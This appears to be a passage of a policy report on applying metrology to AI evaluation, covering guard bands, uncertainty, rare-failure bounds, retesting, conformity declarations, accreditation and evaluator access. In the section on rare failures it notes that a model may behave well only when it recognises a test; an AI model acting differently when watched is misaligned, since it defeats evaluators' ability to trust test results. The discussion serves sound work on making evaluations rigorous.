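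A laboratory that treated all 6,000 replies as independent would have used a standard uncertainty of 0.39 points. It would have set the acceptance limit at 88.6%, estimated the risk at less than one in a million and passed the system. A guard band based on each laboratory's own uncertainty therefore favours laboratories that leave sources of uncertainty out of their budgets. ILAC describes a remedy from doping control, where the guard band depends on a maximum permitted uncertainty and is the same for every laboratory. With a maximum of 1.8 points, every laboratory would use an acceptance limit of 91.0%.

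For a score of 90.0% to pass at a 5% risk, the standard uncertainty must be no more than 2.0 / 1.645, or 1.2 points. The laboratory could achieve this with 1,200 items instead of 400, ten rewordings instead of five, one reply to each instead of three, and 2,700 human labels for the grader instead of 900. These changes would require only twice as many replies from the system, and would reduce the standard uncertainty to 1.16 points and the acceptance limit to 89.9%. The larger test would produce a new score, which might not be 90.0%. The table gives the chance that a system passes, depending on its true pass rate.

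| True pass rate | Original test, no guard band | Original test, 5% guard band | Larger test, 5% guard band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 13% | 0.3% | Below 0.1% |
| 88% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 90% | 87% | 30% | 53% |
| 92% | 99% | 73% | 96% |

A provider whose system truly reaches 90% fails the original test 70% of the time when the guard band is applied, so it has a reason to pay for a more precise test. Without the guard band, an imprecise test benefits providers with poor systems.

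The 13% risk would change if the laboratory took earlier experience into account. It would fall to 0.6% if comparable systems had true pass rates that averaged 93% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and rise to 31% if they averaged 87%. ILAC allows customers to use such information when they have good records for a whole population of instruments. Language models change quickly and few comparable records exist, so it seems safer to judge each system on its own test.

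A test result can also be too uncertain to show either that a model meets the requirement or that it falls short. If a market authority had to be 95% sure of a shortfall before imposing a fine, it could act only on scores below 85.1%. A score between 85.1% and 90.9% would justify neither acceptance nor a fine. ILAC describes rules with four verdicts (pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail), and 90.0% would be a conditional pass under its example with a full guard band. The law would still have to specify whether a product with a conditional pass may be sold. According to *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), the AI Act does not specify the level of confidence required for a claim of conformity.

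### Rare and serious failures

For a serious failure, such as giving usable instructions for a weapon, the requirement might be a rate below one in 1,000. A test may well find no failures at all. To see what this establishes, the laboratory asks which true failure rate p would still produce a clean result 5% of the time. In n independent trials, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

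p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This 95% upper bound is known as the rule of three. Medical researchers use it for complications that have not yet occurred in a trial, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities* (2026) notes. The next table applies it to test sizes from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The popular attack benchmark AdvBench has a size of 520, and the largest of the eight suites examined in that paper has a size of 2,100.

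| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 1 in 174 | 59% |
| 2,100 | 1 in 701 | 12% |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 29,956 | 1 in 10,000 | Practically zero |

A rule that allows no failures will often reject systems that meet the requirement. A system that fails once in 2,000 trials, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. If the rule allows one failure, the laboratory needs about 4,740 trials for the same protection, and the system's chance of passing rises to 32%. The laboratory has to fix the number of permitted failures beforehand, or it will be tempted to extend the test after an unlucky result.

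The trials must also be independent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns against counting several pages of one bank statement as separate trials, and prompts built from one template raise the same problem. A hundred prompts amount to one trial when a human attacker adapts each prompt to the last reply. Failures that the grader misses also raise the upper bound. In the Japanese part of the multilingual exercise, the grader caught only about half of one model's unacceptable replies, and missing half of the failures doubles the bound to about 6/n.

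Even a sound upper bound on a model's failure rate may allow many failures. If the bound is one in 1,000, a product that receives a million risky requests could still fail up to 1,000 times. Testing with a fixed set of prompts becomes impractical for much rarer failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* considers the odds that a model has a given failure rate rather than half that rate. If the given rate is below about one in 70,000, even 100,000 trials without a failure cannot halve those odds.

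A test that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones can provide stronger evidence with fewer trials. Suppose a skilled attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against the model being tested, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. But the laboratory would need both safe and unsafe reference models to measure these rates. The result would also look stronger than it is if the tested model behaves well only when it recognises a test.

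### Several requirements at once

Suppose a system must meet ten requirements, and each test has a guard band that limits the chance of wrongly passing to 5%. A system that falls short on any requirement has at most a 5% chance of passing all ten tests, because it would have to pass that requirement's test. By this reasoning, the rule needs no correction for the number of tests.

JCGM's conformance probability is less reassuring. A system that scores exactly the acceptance limit on all ten tests has a 95% chance of meeting each requirement but, if the ten uncertainties are independent, only a 60% chance of meeting all of them. Both calculations are correct because they measure different probabilities. The 5% is the chance that a system with a known shortfall would pass. If a system has scored exactly the limit on all ten tests, the chance that it fails to meet at least one requirement is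 40%.

If the decision rule must limit the second risk, the laboratory can divide the 5% among the requirements. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* mentions this method, the Bonferroni correction, for systems that must meet several requirements. If each of ten requirements is allotted 0.5%, the acceptance limit in the worked example rises from 90.9% to 92.6%.

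This also increases false rejections, which are already common when a product has to pass many tests. A system with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests passes all of them only 35% of the time. Requirements for small groups of people are especially difficult. If a group's score has a standard uncertainty of 5 points, the acceptance limit for a required 88% is 96.2%, even without any correction. Laboratories need more items for such groups, or the rule will reject many systems that treat them well.

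Correction is also necessary when a provider can choose which results to publish. A system exactly at the tolerance limit on ten requirements has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests, and its provider could advertise only the passes.

### Retesting until the system passes

A provider whose system fails can test it again, which raises the chance that it eventually passes. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026), which concerns factory processes, shows that a process exactly at a fixed threshold passes about half the time without a guard band. If a language model system at the tolerance limit takes up to five independent tests, it has a 97% chance of passing at least once without a guard band and a 23% chance with the 5% guard band.

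Luck matters less if every retest uses the same items, rewordings and grader labels, because only the repeats and the serving conditions then vary. But the provider can adjust its system between tests to the items it failed. Using new items for each retest prevents this, but luck then matters more.

If a system has not changed between tests, the laboratory should combine all the results instead of keeping the best. Suppose the system scores 90.0% on the first test and 91.0% on a second test with 400 new items. The second score alone would pass, but the average is 90.5%. Because the second test adds only items and repeats, the combined standard uncertainty falls only to 1.56 points. The acceptance limit is then 90.6%, so the laboratory still does not accept the system.

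A changed system needs a new test because the old results are for a different product. The authority could set a maximum number of attempts and divide the tolerated risk among them. With three attempts, each would have a tolerated risk of 1.7% and an acceptance limit of 91.8%. Providers would have to register tests before running them, because nobody can correct for undisclosed attempts.

### Who should set the limit and the tolerated risk

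JCGM describes the choice of tolerance and acceptance limits as "business or policy decisions". The AI Act currently leaves most of this choice to the provider.

A numerical limit has clear advantages. An authority can check it, all competitors face the same demand, and no provider can set its own threshold just below the score it happened to get. JCGM gives the example of a shop scale that must read between 999.5 and 1,000.5 g when it weighs a certified 1 kg. A shopkeeper whose scale reads within that range does not have to justify the reading in writing.

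Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that uniform limits cannot work for AI because its uses differ too much. In their example, a system that replaces dermatologists' skin checks would have to perform better than the dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner might be acceptable with lower performance. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) points out that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. Limits also depend on how performance is measured. A limit of 88% on easy questions can be less demanding than one of 80% on hard questions, so a limit means little unless it specifies a reference method.

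A justified argument can take the system's use into account, but a provider may pick the comparison that suits it, such as an average human instead of a good one. The human result also has an uncertainty. Suppose office clerks answer 88% of comparable questions correctly, with an independent standard uncertainty of 1.5 points. The 2-point difference between the system and the clerks then has a standard uncertainty of √(1.78² + 1.5²), or 2.3 points. The chance that the system is really worse than the clerks is about 20%, compared with 13% if the 88% were a fixed threshold.

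*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* proposes general standards for methods, with a profile for each sector that adds metrics and thresholds. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) also calls for a layered approach, in which clear requirements guide providers in choosing tests, metrics, thresholds and changes to the input. It finds that neither current nor planned robustness standards seem sufficient.

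The tolerated risk could be set separately from the limit. It depends mainly on how much worse a false acceptance is than a false rejection. A maximum risk of 5% is right if a false acceptance is 19 times as bad, because a 5% risk means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. If the ratio were below about 7, it would be reasonable to accept the system in the worked example despite its 13% risk. Choosing the ratio requires a judgement about harm to third parties, which seems a better task for a legislator than for a provider or a laboratory.

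The most workable arrangement is probably for the legislator to set the tolerated risk for broad classes of harm, and for sector bodies to set numerical limits where a reference method exists. Where there is no such method, the provider would choose the limit but file it with the authority, along with the reasons for it, before the test. Those reasons may still be weak, but the provider can't have fitted them to the result.

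### What a declared figure should contain

A declared accuracy of 90.0% gives an authority very little to check. If the figure is a best estimate, even a perfect retest would give a lower result about half the time. The provider could also declare a floor, a value that the true pass rate exceeds with 95% probability. In the worked example, the floor is 90.0 − 1.645 × 1.78, or 87.1%.

The authority also needs to know what the provider counted. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful output for 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but the card does not give the number of harmful replies. A reader can calculate an interval for the share of prompts that produced harmful output (0.33% to 3.09%) but not for the share of replies that were harmful, which is closer to what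 users experience. In nine such documents from leading developers, the paper found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator.

ILAC expects a statement of conformity to identify the results it covers, the requirement and the decision rule. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues want providers to document how they selected the test data, estimated the uncertainty and chose the threshold. For the worked example, a declaration that an authority could check might look like this.

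| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of acceptable answers to short factual questions in English under ordinary rewording |
| System | System X, version 2.3, filters on, served by Provider Y |
| Test | Versions of the method and item set, how the items were selected, 5 to 9 October 2026 |
| Counts | 400 items, 5 rewordings, 3 replies to each; the grader passed 5,274 of 6,000 replies |
| Grader | Version, sensitivity of 96% and specificity of 85%, from 900 human labels |
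| Result | 90.0% ± 3.6 points (k = 2) after correction for the grader's errors |
| Uncertainty for a retest with the same items, rewordings and grader | ± 1.1 points (k = 2) |
| Floor | 87.1% (95% confidence, one-sided) |
| Groups | Score, number of items and uncertainty for each relevant group |
| Requirement | At least 88%, with its source or the provider's reasons, and the date when it was fixed |
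| Decision rule | Accept if the risk of a shortfall is at most 5%, which means a score of at least 90.9% |
| Other tests of this version | None |
| Verdict | The test does not establish that the system meets the requirement |

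## Keeping the method valid over time

The declaration for System X is useful to an authority only if the authority can trust a laboratory it has never visited and knows that the test method still works. A method can stop working when test questions leak or attackers find new techniques. Other fields have long had ways to establish trust between distant laboratories, but their methods rarely go out of date so quickly.

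### How a result comes to count elsewhere

Suppose a Finnish laboratory measures lead in drinking water, and a Portuguese authority has to decide whether to rely on the result. The laboratory will normally be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Before granting accreditation, a national accreditation body sends assessors to watch the staff work and examine how the laboratory validates its methods, evaluates uncertainty, keeps records and protects its impartiality. The accreditation covers only the tests on a published list, called the scope, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in water may not be accredited to measure it in soil.

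Assessors see a laboratory on only a few days, so the standard also requires it to compare its results with those of other laboratories, through proficiency tests where suitable ones exist. The Portuguese authority must also trust the Finnish accreditation body, so accreditation bodies assess one another. Those that pass sign an arrangement, set up through ILAC, to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. National metrology institutes have had a separate arrangement since 1999. Each institute publishes a list of what it can measure and with what uncertainty, and other institutes review it. Much of the evidence comes from key comparisons.

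| Arrangement | What it checks | What it would need for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Whether a laboratory is competent to carry out the listed tests | A validated written method to put in the scope |
| Proficiency testing | Whether its results are close enough to an assigned value | Check models with agreed scores |
| Recognition among accreditation bodies | Whether they assess laboratories equally strictly | Assessors who understand these tests |
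| Recognition among metrology institutes | Whether their measurements agree | A key comparison for a defined measurand such as μ |

It is unclear whether any laboratory is accredited to test the robustness of language models. A certificate that mentions "software" or "AI" is not enough to show this, because only the scope of accreditation shows which property the laboratory is accredited to test and by which method. ISO/IEC 17025 accepts methods that a laboratory has developed and validated itself, so a laboratory could be accredited before any reference method exists. Accreditation is evidence that a laboratory carries out its method competently, but not that different methods measure the same thing. Two laboratories, each accredited for its own method, could therefore report 86% and 80% for the same system.

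### The programmes under way

EURAMET, the association of European metrology institutes, came close to funding some of the missing groundwork. One topic in its 2025 call for research projects, described in *Metrological foundations for benchmarking the performance of Artificial Intelligence*, offered up to €2.6 million of EU money for a project of up to three years. The project was to produce metrics for accuracy, robustness and explainability, benchmark procedures with standardised datasets, and a method for assessing decision risks. At least three use cases had to come from medicine or other high-risk uses, such as calculating radiotherapy doses, and from metrology itself. The topic did not focus on language models, and it concerned the uncertainty of an AI system's outputs, which is closer to answer uncertainty than to score uncertainty.

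The topic did not lead to a project. Independent referees ranked the proposals in November 2025, according to EURAMET's *Metrology Partnership Call 2025*. EURAMET's *Selected Research Topics (SRTs) for Metrology Partnership Call 2025 Regulation* lists the topic as "Not Funded", along with a health topic on AI benchmark data for neurodegenerative diseases. At least one team must have applied, because the list has a separate label for topics without a bid. Only nine of the 18 topics in the same part of the call received funding, so the rejection is weak evidence about whether the idea was sound.

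The research institute RISE is preparing a new attempt. Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency, gave it SEK 245,000 to work on an application to EURAMET between May and September 2026 (*Metrologically based methods and tools*, 2026). RISE wants to use item response theory, the family of statistical models that includes the Rasch model, to measure the abilities of AI models and the demands of their tasks.

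EURAMET also planned to hold an online workshop between mid-September and mid-October 2026. According to EURAMET's *Building Trustworthy AI for European Science*, the workshop's results will inform a 2027 call for pre-normative research, which prepares the ground for standards. If that call follows the 2025 timetable, referees will rank the proposals in November 2027, a month before the AI Act's first date for high-risk systems. A three-year project would then finish no earlier than late 2030.

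Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has awarded £10.5 million before tax to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national metrology institute, for work from April 2026 to March 2030, according to its contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). The average of about £2.6 million a year is more than EURAMET's ceiling for its whole project. The work includes research on evaluation and performance measures, with a focus on highly capable systems, and help for companies that develop assurance products. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* reports that the centre is part of an £11 million fund for AI assurance, so the contract accounts for nearly all of that money.

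NPL announced the Centre for AI Measurement in January 2026 and scheduled its official launch for 10 November. The agenda in NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* includes two short talks on measurement protocols. One is about moving from frameworks to protocols, which is the step that a reference method requires. In *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, Crick (2026) explains that a call for evidence, which closed on 9 October, was to help decide which testing problems the centre would address first.

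China published guidelines for a national AI metrology system in 2026. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the National Development and Reform Commission issued them, according to 24 Chasa, a Bulgarian newspaper relaying a Chinese state media report. The guidelines cover six areas, including basic support, core technologies, technical standards for metrology and a metrology services industry. The newspaper's account mentions no budget and no test for language models, so it is evidence of an official plan but not of a working method.

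NIST's AI centre in the United States is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 unpublished chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the centre. The questions have both harmless and dangerous applications. Scale tested about 30 models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Models answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous. DualChem is useful for measuring dangerous knowledge and refusals, but it does not measure robustness to rewording.

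NIST's draft AI 200-2 is a guide for organisations that build their own evaluations, and it does not supply a common test either. Its method has four stages, according to NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST invited comments on the definitions of these four terms until 6 October 2026, which suggests that even these basic definitions are unsettled.

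International contact has also begun. BIPM (2026) planned a workshop with sessions on AI safety and on methods for assessing AI systems. The agenda lists speakers from institutes in Singapore, Britain, South Korea, Russia, Argentina and Germany. Mutual recognition would require these institutes to measure the same thing and publish how far their results differ.

### When to revise, and what carries over

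Several authors argue that a single test before release is not enough. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, argue that evaluation has to control a system as it changes, and warn that testing software can fail unnoticed. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) make a legal case for ongoing evaluation and find that existing American public law already authorizes it. A reference method would have to turn this general advice into specific triggers, and the scheme below is one way to do so.

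| Trigger | What to redo | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the system | Test of the system, and a check of the grader on its replies | Questions, established answers and written method |
| Saturated question set | New, harder questions, and every comparison between top systems | Earlier verdicts against a fixed requirement |
| Leaked question set | New questions, and tests of systems that may have trained on the old ones | Results for systems whose training ended before the leak |
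| New class of attack | Tests of affected systems against that class | Results for the older classes, if the system is unchanged |
| Drift on the check model | Search for the cause, and tests since the last sound check | Results from before that check |
| Withdrawal of the grader | Calibration of a new grader with human labels | Stored replies, which the new grader can mark |

Organisers could use the method's version number to show how far results remain comparable. The specimen method is version 1.0.0. The last digit would change for corrections that cannot affect scores. The middle digit would change for new materials with the same measurand, such as fresh questions from the same population, so that old and new scores still estimate the same μ. The first digit would change when the measurand changes. A required pass rate of 88% set under version 1 would then be meaningless under version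 2 and would have to be set again.

A provider that changes its model can start with a short test in which both versions answer the same 400 questions once. Suppose the old version passes 30 questions that the new one fails, and the new version passes 12 that the old one fails. The pass rate has fallen by 18 / 400, or 4.5 points. The uncertainty of this difference comes only from the 42 questions with different verdicts and is about √42 / 400, or 1.6 points. The fall exceeds the expanded uncertainty of 3.2 points, so the new version needs a full test. A test of this size could easily miss a fall of 2 points, so a smaller difference would not prove that nothing had changed.

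**Saturation.** Suppose two systems fail 10 and 5 of 500 questions, with no failures in common. Their scores of 98% and 99% differ by 1.0 point, and the expanded uncertainty of this difference is about 1.5 points. Errors in the established answers could also account for all 15 failures. The set is therefore no longer useful for ranking these systems. But both clearly exceed a requirement of 88%, so an authority that only enforces this requirement has no reason to replace the set.

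To help detect a leak, the organisers can write new questions by the same process as the originals and use the check model to test whether the new ones are harder.

| | Old questions | Fresh questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| Check model | 78% | 77% | 1 point |

The new model's score fell 9 points more than the difficulty of the fresh questions seems to explain. With 500 questions in each set, and all four scores treated as independent, the expanded uncertainty of this figure is about 6.5 points, so leakage is a likely explanation. The comparison works only if the check model's training ended before the old questions could leak. Also, a change in difficulty that lowers the check model's score by 1 point may not lower a stronger model's score by exactly 1 point.

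**A new class of attack.** Suppose a system resists 95% of attacks in each of four known classes, but only 40% in a newly discovered class. If the organisers add the new class to the average, the score falls from 95% to 84% although the system has not changed. A customer comparing this year's score with last year's would conclude that the system had become weaker. It seems better to report the new class separately at first, and to include it in the average only when the first digit of the version number changes.

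**Drift.** The earlier limits for the check model, two standard deviations either side of 78.0%, work well for occasional checks, but a laboratory that checks every week would have a 91% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Limits of three standard deviations reduce that chance to 13%, but a lasting shift of 0.6 points would take 44 weeks to detect on average.

Factories solve this problem with a cumulative sum, which adds up small deviations. Each week, the laboratory calculates

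new sum = old sum + (78.0 − score) − 0.3,

and replaces a negative result with zero. It raises an alarm when the sum reaches 3.0 points. If the score settles at 77.4%, the sum grows by 0.3 a week and reaches the limit after ten weeks. With a matching sum for upward drift, false alarms occur about once in 465 weeks. After an alarm, the laboratory has to review every result since the shift probably began.

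### Slow standards and fast models

Standards require consensus among many parties and take years to write, while developers replace their models within months. VSL, the Dutch metrology institute, describes this mismatch in *Metrology as a cornerstone for trustworthy AI* and asks how standards work can become faster without becoming less reliable. The EU's own standards for accuracy and robustness are already late.

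Much of a test method, however, does not depend on any particular model. The definition of μ, the uncertainty calculation and the decision rule could stay the same for a decade, while the questions, attacks and grader change every few months. A standard could contain the stable parts and refer to the changing ones as separate materials that a maintenance body reissues. Accreditation similarly allows a flexible scope, under which a laboratory can adopt an updated method without waiting for a new assessment.

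This solution would let the maintenance body raise the legal requirement without a vote, by issuing harder questions. The organisers could limit this power by requiring the check models' scores on every new set to be within, say, 1 point of their scores on the old one. A set that fell outside this range would have to go through the slower procedure.

Early agreement also risks making a poor measure permanent. BBQ accuracy became a common bias result for new models even though it correlates with reasoning more strongly than other bias tests do. Official status would give developers a stronger reason to train for a high score. In *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, Chowdhury and Kumar cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a metric stops measuring what matters once it becomes a target.

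It would help if a method expired after three years unless its organisers presented new evidence of validity, because companies with good scores could not then keep it in use just by resisting change. Laboratories could also run a rival measure on some of the systems and check whether the two measures rank them alike. Storing replies makes it easier to change the definition of an acceptable answer, because a laboratory can regrade them, though it cannot use them to find out how a system would have answered new questions. Waiting for a perfect measure lets the metrics that companies choose for themselves become standard practice.

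### Who can afford the tests

The specimen method for μ generates 5,000 replies of 500 tokens each, or 2.5 million tokens, which cost $25 at an assumed price of $10 per million. Human labour costs far more. If two reviewers each spend three minutes on each of 900 replies, the labelling takes 90 hours, and writing and checking 500 questions may take several hundred hours more.

Tests of agents can be expensive even without this labour. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, reports that several agents each cost tens of thousands of dollars to test on the ExploitBench benchmark, excluding engineering work. A €20,000 test takes 2% of the annual revenue of a product that earns €1 million a year, but only 0.002% for one that earns €1 billion. These shares increase when frequent updates require repeat tests.

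A shared method could still reduce the disadvantage of small companies. Without one, each provider has to choose metrics, write questions and defend its choices to an authority, which is easiest for a company with its own research department. If organisers issue the questions and grader calibrations, all users share the cost of that work, and short paired tests keep the checking of minor updates affordable. This only partly solves the problem for agents, because much of the cost of testing them recurs with every run. Public money would probably have to cover some of it.

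### Access, independence and evidence

Outside evaluators can usually test a commercial model only as far as its developer permits. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship as lopsided, with potential conflicts of interest and no uniform rules. In September 2026, executives of six large companies signed a voluntary document that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. By then, several developers had also promised to embed evaluators, which means giving outsiders much the same access to internal systems and staff as employees have.

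Accreditation addresses part of this problem by obliging a laboratory to identify threats to its impartiality, but it gives the laboratory no right of access and does not stop a developer from hiring a more accommodating evaluator. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, goes further and states that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them or make any payment depend on the findings. It also calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose what access they had. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

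These rules make honest work possible but do not ensure that it is informative. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the more basic problem in its title and asks how to ensure that such access produces useful results.

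Internal access does not by itself tighten the bound on a model's failure rate. If an embedded evaluator who can read every internal document tries 50 independent harmful requests and the model refuses them all, the 95% upper bound is still about 6%. A laboratory without internal access that sends 3,000 such requests through the ordinary user interface and finds no failure can set the bound at 0.1%.

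An outside laboratory can't confirm that the developer served it the same version as other customers, or see how the company handled an earlier incident. An embedded evaluator with access can answer such questions, which no pass rate can settle. To make a claim about a rate, the embedded evaluator needs a defined measurand, a written method, enough independent trials and an uncertainty budget, just as any other laboratory does. Access then improves the result, for example by letting the evaluator verify the model version and inspect the filters.

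Closer access also creates a conflict over confidentiality. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that developers want to protect their systems while evaluators have to protect their unpublished test questions. An evaluator who runs these questions on the developer's computers may have to retire them afterwards. The two sides could instead use a locked computing environment that prevents either from copying the other's files, but both would first need a way to inspect it.

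Payment is harder to settle by technical means. A provider that chooses and pays its laboratory can switch to another after an unwelcome result, even if the fee doesn't depend on the verdict. Providers could instead pay into a common fund, with an authority assigning an accredited laboratory to each test. This would work only if several laboratories were accredited for the same method, because otherwise the choice of laboratory could decide the verdict.
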